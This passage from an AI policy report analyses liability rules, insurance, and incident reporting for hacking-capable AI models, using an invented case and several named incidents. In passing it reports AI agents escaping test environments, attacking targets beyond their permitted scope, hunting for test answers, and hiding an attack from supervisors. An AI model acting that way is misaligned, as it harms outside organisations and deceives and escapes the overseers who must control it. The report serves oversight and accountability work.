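The analogy might hold even when criminals are involved. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage, because anyone who stores explosives can expect thieves. A developer whose model weights are a target for thieves is in a similar position. Courts in other states don't have to follow this ruling, though, and the doctrine covers physical harm, so it might not help a firm with purely financial losses.

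TechNet (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, objects that strict liability is meant for inherently dangerous activities, not for technology that almost every industry uses. It adds that developers would lose their incentive to invest in safety if they had to pay however careful they were. The second point is weak. If $1 million of extra monitoring would prevent $3 million of expected claims, a strictly liable developer saves $2 million by paying for it. Under negligence, the developer gains only if a court would have found it careless to go without the extra monitoring.

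A more serious worry is that strict liability would discourage useful work. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it would discourage only work whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. But a developer doesn't receive the whole benefit. When a Glasswing partner repairs widely used software, millions of people who pay Anthropic nothing become safer. Weil would subsidize such benefits directly rather than excuse developers from paying for harm. A government could, for example, pay for hospitals' access to a restricted model.

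### Punitive damages for risks too large to insure

Strict liability can't deter a company from risking a loss far larger than it could pay. A developer worth $50 billion loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. Weil therefore proposes making the developer pay punitive damages for the larger risk when a smaller accident shows that the risk existed. The victims of that accident would receive these damages on top of compensation for their own losses.

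Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| N | The expected harm from disasters too large to compensate |
| CP | This victim's own loss |
| CT | The total expected harm that the developer could compensate |
| EP | How closely the risk of disaster is tied to this victim's kind of injury |
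| EA | The average of that figure across all the compensable harm |

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected cost, N, is $100 million. The model costs two companies $10 million each, so their total loss, CT, is $20 million.

Intruders with a stolen password attacked the first company. Precautions that halved the expected harm from stolen passwords would reduce the risk of disaster by 10 per cent, so EP is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The model attacked the second company without instructions and hid this from its supervisors. Precautions that halved the expected harm from that behaviour would reduce the risk of disaster by 40 per cent, so EP is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. The average, EA, is 0.5.

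- First company: $100 million × (10 ÷ 20) × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = $20 million
- Second company: $100 million × (10 ÷ 20) × (0.8 ÷ 0.5) = $80 million

The developer pays $100 million in punitive damages and $20 million in compensation, which together equal the harm its release could have been expected to cause. The last part of the formula also discourages developers from preventing only the small, visible accidents, which Weil accepts they would be tempted to do.

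CT is hard to estimate. Weil suggests that a jury could use the harm the system actually did as CT, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after such a failure. This shortcut sets damages too low if the harm was unlikely. If the two attacks had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, CT should be $2 million, and the formula would give punitive damages of $1 billion. With the shortcut, the developer would pay $100 million one time in ten, or $10 million on average, for a $100 million risk.

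The rarer near misses are, the larger each punitive award has to be, until no developer can pay it. Weil calculates that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if ten occur. He accepts that governments might then need to approve models in advance.

A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil replies that any regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. But he also says that N should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model, so the jury would have to disregard some of what it learned from the failure.

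There are large legal obstacles to basing punitive damages on harm that didn't happen. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that courts have never done so, and that they award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. But the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and states can't override that limit. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and each person receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1.

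Weil has since suggested that courts consider such damages in cases like the Hugging Face attack. He concedes that the risk of disaster there may have been small, because the agents seemed to be looking only for the test answers. But he argues that once OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and the models had escaped, only that narrow goal limited the damage.

### The New York and Rhode Island bills

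The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (A 8833, 2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would put strict liability into law. Under both bills, a developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human adult did it, unless the user or an intermediary that modified the system was responsible.

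| | New York A 8833 | Rhode Island H 8052 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | Only non-users | Anyone injured |
| When the developer isn't strictly liable | The user or intermediary intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user or intermediary intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
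| Effect of the special defences | They defeat only the strict liability claim | They also defeat claims under existing law |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Rhode Island bill failed in this year's session, according to *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI* (Castro, 2026). BillTrack50 recorded the New York bill in committee on 7 January 2026, seven months after Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it. It will lapse with the legislative session at the end of the year unless both houses pass it.

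The bills would have helped Hugging Face considerably. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so it couldn't escape liability by blaming the user. It would be liable in negligence if its staff were careless and strictly liable otherwise, at least for any model above New York's thresholds.

Restricted releases expose a gap in the New York version. OpenAI publishes figures on how often its hacking models go beyond their permitted targets, and it could argue that a partner who had read them should have anticipated such an attack. If the partner had nonetheless used the model with reasonable care, the victim might have no claim against either company. Rhode Island's wording avoids this because its test is whether the user was negligent.

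Both bills let a developer avoid liability if its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. They also excuse a "capabilities failure", in which the system performs worse than its user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it. Although the Rhode Island bill is meant to help victims, its defences would also defeat ordinary negligence and product liability claims. If a developer carelessly advertised a model as able to detect every intruder and it missed one, a customer who could sue today might lose that right.

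TechNet calls the defences vague, because nobody has established a human standard for a model that does many jobs. A restricted hacking model is an easier case, since a court can compare it with a professional security tester. TechNet also objects that the bills presume an AI system has the state of mind that a person acting similarly would have had. But a court can apply that presumption by comparing behaviour, without deciding whether the model has a mind.

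The comparison can still be difficult. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation before it published malicious software. To rebut the presumption, Anthropic could argue that a human tester whose employer had said there was no internet access might have believed the same. That argument would be much weaker for Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company and carried on.

### Negligence and recognised standards

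TechNet wants lawmakers to keep negligence as the standard for liability and let developers defend themselves by showing that they followed recognised safety frameworks. Developers would then know in advance what the law requires. According to Weil, Anthropic took a similar position in 2024 on California's vetoed AI bill. Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm.

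Standards already influence negligence cases without any new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary frameworks such as the one from the US standards agency NIST can help a court decide what reasonable care requires. But following industry practice isn't enough to show reasonable care. The paper cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's operator at fault for not having a working radio, although most tugboats had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save.

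Weil replies that nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every recognised practice and still release something dangerous. His objection is strongest for new abilities. A standard written in early 2026 might have required an isolated test environment, but nobody knew then how persistently agents would try to get out of it. Standards work well for known weaknesses such as shared passwords, because the precautions are familiar and cheap.

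### Safe harbours

A safe harbour goes further than a standard by protecting a developer that follows approved practices. California came close to adopting one. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, SB 813 originally gave developers a defence against certain civil claims if a private body designated by the state attorney general had certified their systems. State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

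The defence would have given developers a reason to submit to outside checks, and a small developer could have relied on the certificate instead of arguing over technical evidence. But a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and victims would have borne the losses caused by its mistakes.

The version Governor Newsom signed in September has no such defence. An audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer can show a jury a good audit, but a victim can still argue that the auditor missed something. Auditors may charge the developer market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result.

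That compromise is better than the original because it rewards careful developers and still leaves victims a chance of winning, although it gives developers less reason to volunteer. It won't help anyone soon, since the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for auditors.

### Limits on liability for catastrophes

Illinois's SB 3444 is the most generous proposal for developers. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill would shield them from liability when a frontier model kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only to developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

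OpenAI supported the bill, saying it reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically disregards fault when a company does something highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers. The threshold also has an odd effect, since a careless developer would have to pay if its model seriously injured 99 people but not 100. The hypothetical case falls well below both thresholds, so the shield wouldn't protect its developer.

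Under the bill, victims would bear a $2 billion loss even though a large developer could pay a judgment of that size. A supporter could argue that no company can pay for the worst disasters, which may be true of a $1 trillion loss.

SB 3444 was still before a Senate committee in late March (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project gave it a slim chance (Capitol Fax, *It’s just a bill*, 2026). In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

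### What insurers cover now

No standard insurance policy clearly covers a developer against claims from victims of attacks that used its model. General liability policies pay for injuries and damage to physical property, but the usual American wording doesn't count electronic data as property. Cyber policies mainly cover the policyholder's own costs after a breach of its systems and claims from people whose data it held.

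The logistics firm's cyber insurer might therefore pay part of the firm's lost income and then try to recover the money from the partner. The developer's cyber insurer could refuse to pay because nobody broke into the developer's network. Professional liability policies for technology companies are a closer fit, but insurers design them mainly for customers' complaints. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and many cyber policies exclude war and some attacks by states.

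Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London do sell cover for AI that performs badly, such as a chatbot that gives customers false information, but that is a much smaller risk than a model that can hack.

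Large developers can negotiate their own policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion at which the Illinois shield would begin. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) treats commercial insurance against AI catastrophes as a future possibility.

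### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, couldn't release the model. Victims would have a better chance of being paid, and the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's safeguards. It could charge less, for example, if every partner used short-lived access keys. Such pricing would influence even an overconfident developer that never expected to lose a lawsuit.

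TechNet says developers would find their liability under Rhode Island's bill hard to predict or insure. A restricted release makes that liability easier to predict, because the insurer knows who the partners are and can inspect their security. But many partners could still suffer from the same flaw at once.

Suppose that each of the developer's 60 partners has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $40 million loss. The expected total loss is $24 million a year. If the incidents are independent, more than three losses in one year would be very unlikely, so $120 million in cover would nearly always be enough. If one flaw exposes all 60 accounts together, the expected total could still be $24 million, but the insurer would face a 1 per cent chance a year of paying $2.4 billion.

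A law requiring full cover for such a loss might amount to a ban for all but the richest developers. Weil would accept a ban on a system that nobody will insure. A fixed minimum level of cover, perhaps $500 million, would be easier to introduce and would still cover most single break-ins, but it would leave the largest risks to other rules.

Insurance should begin before external release. OpenAI hadn't released the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a duty to insure that began with release wouldn't have applied to it. Weil wants the requirement to start with internal deployment and perhaps earlier. Insurers would then have to set a price before anyone had measured the model's abilities. They could base the first premium on the abilities the developer expects and adjust it after testing. A sensible deadline for cover would be the first test that lets a model use software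 tools, because it can then begin to harm outsiders on its own, although thieves could copy the weights even sooner.

### Sharing the largest losses

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. If a disaster cost $50 billion and the liable developer could pay $20 billion, three rivals with risk shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would split the remaining $30 billion, paying $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. Friedman bases this on the American system in which surviving insurers help to pay the claims of a failed one.

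The rivals would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety tools. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could agree on safety practices. Restricted models would make it hard for rivals to watch each other, because they often can't use or test a competitor's most dangerous model. Google, as a Glasswing partner, was an exception.

Developers might take more risks if others shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the liable company spend everything it has before the others pay. He would allow exceptions if the company's collapse would be dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its assets. The shared money could then be a loan that the company has to repay. He also points out that victims already bear the cost when a company takes a risk it can't pay for, so sharing would move that cost to the industry.

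His scheme works only after a court has found somebody liable, so it wouldn't help a hospital that couldn't identify the model behind an attack. A fund paid for by a levy on developers could compensate the hospital without proof of fault, as the American fund for vaccine injuries does for injured patients. But the developers' fund would need a way to tell attacks made with AI from ordinary hacking, and the levy wouldn't reward a careful developer unless it varied with risk.

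American nuclear liability law combines several of these ideas. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each nuclear plant must buy private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether the public should pay the rest. In exchange for this cap, operators give up most of their legal defences in the most serious accidents, so victims receive money faster.

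Kierans and colleagues see the liability cap as a possible reward for AI developers that accept federal certification and document their risks thoroughly. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, a rule that would also suit cases where model weights are stolen. But they acknowledge that capping payments doesn't reduce the danger.

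Weil rejects the nuclear liability model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can control the risk that the liability cap leaves with the public. He sees no way to write equivalent rules for frontier models, and a cap would remove the developer's reason for caution where the potential harm is greatest. His argument is persuasive as long as safety depends mainly on the developer's judgment. The industry-wide layer is still worth copying without the cap, because it gives victims more money while keeping the company that caused the harm liable.

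### The $40 million loss under three rules

To compare the rules, suppose the outsiders damaged the logistics firm's equipment, so the firm can claim for its lost business. The firm and the developer were careful. The partner was careless and can pay only $10 million. The outsiders and the contractor pay nothing. The partner has promised to indemnify the developer. The compulsory policy covers $100 million after the developer pays the first $5 million.

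| Rule | Developer pays | Partner pays | Insurer pays | Firm bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| Strict liability, large developer | $30 million | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability, developer with only $12 million | $12 million | $10 million | Nothing | $18 million |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance, either developer | $5 million | $10 million | $25 million | Nothing |

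In the last row, the insurer pays the firm $35 million and then recovers $10 million from the partner under the indemnity. The insurer would probably then raise the developer's premium, and the developer could pass the increase on to its other partners through higher prices.

The table assumes a broad rule like Alaska's, which covers crimes by intruders. The New York and Rhode Island bills wouldn't make this developer strictly liable, because the people using the model intended the attack.

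Strict liability would also change little if the partner could pay the full $40 million. The partner would owe that amount directly under negligence, while under strict liability the developer would pay first and then recover the money from the partner through the indemnity. A legislature that wanted developers to bear the cost would have to restrict such indemnities as well.

The rules differ most when nobody was careless. If the model had attacked the firm without instructions during a partner's well-run test, the firm would bear all $40 million under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the full $40 million, and the indemnity probably wouldn't apply because the partner had kept to its terms. With compulsory insurance, the developer would pay $5 million and its insurer $35 million.

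## Proposals on reporting and oversight

No American law is known to have required Anthropic to report the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Several researchers and legislators want developers to report such events before they lead to harm. Others want to place independent evaluators inside the companies or require a licence for the most dangerous models.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

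Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In California, the near-miss rule would probably cover both the April access and the attack on Hugging Face if the law defined a near miss broadly enough. In the EU, a rule on internal use would settle whether the AI Act applies to models still being tested.

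Near misses are useful because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares incident reporting in nine American industries. It cites a hospital study in which less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused none. The escape that OpenAI noticed in late May was a near miss.

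A reporting law would probably have to say what developers must monitor, because they can report only what they notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) examined how regulators and independent groups define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents, and found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. It also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Only about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though companies may do more than they publish.

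*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems assumes an incident is a single failure of one system. The paper recommends that the guidance also cover harm that builds up through repeated events or through several systems interacting. The German wiki shows why this matters, since none of its 15,000 edits would have been worth reporting on its own.

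### Partners, evaluators and victims

An incident may begin at a company that has no duty to report it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public about the hacks nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If evaluators had their own duty to report, a regulator wouldn't have to depend on the developer to learn of an incident.

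Aviation offers some evidence that extra reporters help. Wei and Heim describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. For a restricted model, partners and evaluators are the obvious first reporters to add because they hold the credentials and some of the logs.

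GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would help victims who can't tell whose model attacked them. But none of its seven recommendations would require a developer whose model has attacked an organisation to warn that organisation. A law could require every developer to give the immediate notice that OpenAI promised in Australia.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have already agreed to share information with each other about threats, including unauthorised access to their models. How they use the agreement is unclear, and it doesn't require them to notify outside organisations such as hospitals.

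### One report for many authorities

A single recipient for incident reports would save time in the first days of an incident. Companies and citizens can report an oil spill or a railway accident to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which passes each report to the right agency. Congress could create a similar center for AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, includes incident reporting and independent audits, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026).

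*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 questions, and people who found a flaw in several models often had to complete several forms. The researchers built a tool that requires only six answers and can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases, but it does not yet produce reports in the format a particular regulator requires.

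A common form for incident reports is more realistic than an international recipient, because governments won't readily share details of models that can hack. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that incident reports are useful only if regulators in different countries can interpret them. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's form currently leaves most questions about causes until later, while the OECD's framework calls for detailed categories from the start.

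### Too many reports, leaks and silence

Near-miss reporting could overwhelm a regulator. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, a regulator that received 10 reports of harm a year could expect up to 3,000 near-miss reports as well. The Commission's proposal to limit data breach reports to high-risk cases suggests that low thresholds produce reports regulators don't need. Developers could instead report break-ins and unauthorised use individually and summarise minor events every three months.

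Vague thresholds cause underreporting. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

The security objection is serious. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and their tool keeps no copies of reports by default. In January 2024, intruders got into a system that the US cybersecurity agency CISA used to collect chemical plants' security plans. A first report should therefore leave out working exploits and the partner's prompts. The regulator rarely needs them to decide whether somebody is in danger.

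Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that companies might hide problems if a report could automatically lead to punishment or a shutdown. Experience in aviation supports his view. Since 1975 NASA has collected more than 2 million confidential safety reports from pilots and others in the industry. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

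Voluntary reporting failed on the railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined the scheme. AI developers are few and compete fiercely, so they may be just as reluctant. Compulsory reporting has worked in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. The evidence supports compulsory reporting of serious events, with legal protection for reports of near misses.

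GovAI suggests piloting protection from liability arising from reports. IAPS's earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed combining this protection with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. For example, a patient's lawyer couldn't quote the developer's report as an admission, but could still use the logs to prove what happened.

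Individuals who report problems also need protection. Only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues studied accept anonymous reports. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors who report certain AI dangers or security weaknesses. Covering contractors matters for restricted models because a contractor may be the first to notice that someone has shared a password.

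### Security rules for access programmes

Some controls have to be in place before release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. OpenAI's difficulty in shutting down its research models after the Hugging Face attack suggests that maintaining this ability isn't trivial.

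A rule that takes effect at release wouldn't have covered those models. As with compulsory insurance, it would be better for the rule to take effect at the first test in which a model can use software tools, and for protection of the weights to start even earlier.

Lawmakers could set minimum access standards for partners. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government ensure that companies renting out computing power check who their customers are, according to GovAI. A similar rule for restricted models would need to cover each user as well as the organisation, since the contractor in the invented case worked for an approved partner.

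American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens already work under similar rules. They must register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it later recovers the material.

The equivalent standard for a hacking model could be modest. Each user would have a personal account and a physical security device, access keys would expire within hours, and the partner would receive alerts about unfamiliar locations or unusual activity. The developer would test these controls before granting access and once a year afterwards. Applying them to every security product would be excessive, so the standard should depend on which requests the model will carry out. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, needs tighter controls than GPT-5.6 Sol, which carries out very few hacking requests.

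### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It isn't clear what access OpenAI's evaluators have.

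METR's six-person team has desks, company computers and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

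Other evaluators have less freedom. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio is at the lowest and needs approval before it publishes. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without it.

This arrangement addresses a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI limited the outside researchers to one week of events. People who already work inside a company can notice a problem before its managers decide whom to invite. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because banks get whole teams with decades of practice.

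METR can't see customer data, which for a restricted release would normally include a partner's prompts and the model's answers. It might be able to show that Anthropic monitors its partners badly, but it couldn't read the logs to find out what an intruder had done, so somebody else would have to investigate that. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would also remove the developer's control over the scope of those investigations.

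### Licensing

A licensing requirement would let a government block a dangerous release in advance. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body in September 2023.

The regulator would need people who can judge whether a model is safe, many of whom work for developers. A slow decision could also keep a useful model from defenders while attackers used a different one. Another risk is that officials act without published criteria, as they did with the export controls on Mythos 5.

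Licensing the access programme would be easier than licensing the model. An inspector can check whether access keys expire and whether a partner knows who its users are, without predicting everything the model might do. The regulator could suspend a programme that failed these checks. Licensing the programme wouldn't stop a model from escaping during the developer's own tests, so the rules on testing would still be needed. Licensing models would become easier to justify if evaluators could measure more reliably how dangerous they are.

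### A minimum incident protocol

The strongest parts of these proposals could be combined into a short protocol. It would apply to any model that a developer restricts because of its dangerous abilities, starting with the first test that gives the model software tools. Reports would go to one national body, which would forward them to other authorities. In the EU, the AI Office would fill this role.

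| Event | Who acts | What they do | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone uses the model without approval or beyond it, or the model leaves its permitted targets | Partner, cloud host or evaluator | Stop the activity and tell the developer | Stop immediately; tell the developer within 24 hours of reasonable suspicion |
| The developer learns of such an event | Developer | Report to the national recipient, even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours |
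| Someone may have copied the weights, or a person may be in danger | Developer | Send an urgent report to the recipient | 24 hours |
| Evidence suggests that the model has entered an outside organisation's systems | Developer | Warn that organisation | 24 hours |
| A safeguard fails, but nothing leaves the test environment or the partner's approved targets | Developer | Include it in a confidential summary | Every three months |

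The partner would also have to meet the access standards, preserve its logs and help the developer read them. If the developer didn't confirm within 72 hours that it had reported the event, the partner would have to report it directly. Evaluators would have the same duty.

The developer would search its logs for outside victims within 48 hours of learning about an intrusion. Everyone involved would keep the relevant records for five years, as the EU's Code of Practice already requires of developers that sign it. The developer would mark each answer in its first report as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this because early information is often incomplete. An independent investigator would examine any theft of weights, injury or break-in at an outside organisation.

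The recipient couldn't use a near-miss summary to fine the developer, and nobody could use an incident report as an admission in court. Failing to report, or deliberately filing a false report, would carry a penalty.

### The protocol in the invented case

The protocol would change what happened after the partner noticed the outsiders on 10 March 2027:

| Date | Action under the protocol |
| --- | --- |
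| 10 March | The partner disables the shared credential itself |
| 11 March | The partner tells the developer, which begins searching the logs |
| 13 March | The developer finishes the search and finds the two break-ins |
| 14 March | The developer's deadlines for reporting the unauthorised use and warning the logistics firm and the hospital |
| 16 March | The developer's deadline for an urgent report, if it first learns on 15 March that patients are in danger |

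The partner would cut off the outsiders' access up to a day earlier, and the developer would notify both victims by 14 March. But if the outsiders had already done the damage by 10 March, faster reporting wouldn't prevent the $40 million loss or the patients' injuries.

The access standards could have prevented more. If the shared key had expired after 12 hours and the contractor had needed a physical device to renew it, the outsiders would have lost access by 2 March. They could still have attacked someone on the first day or persuaded the contractor to renew the key.

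The protocol would take up developers' staff time. If each of the 60 partners raised one alert a month and the developer needed three hours to check each one, the checks would take 2,160 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time job. For a programme with 650 partners, the size of Google's Fairwind at its launch, they would take 23,400 hours, or about 13 jobs. Small partners might find the security requirements harder to afford, and some hospitals that need the model most could drop out.

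Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and a hospital that disconnects its network because of a false alarm may have to cancel treatment. The developer should therefore say how certain it is and give the hospital's technicians enough detail to check the warning. Searching the logs may also expose a partner's unrepaired flaws to more people. Legal protection for reports would deprive victims of one possible piece of evidence but give them a warning and better-preserved logs.

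Developers could adopt most of these proposals now, without waiting for a legislature. They could put the access standards, the 24-hour notice and the log search into their contracts, and promise to warn victims. The single recipient, the legal protection and the penalties for silence would need legislation.
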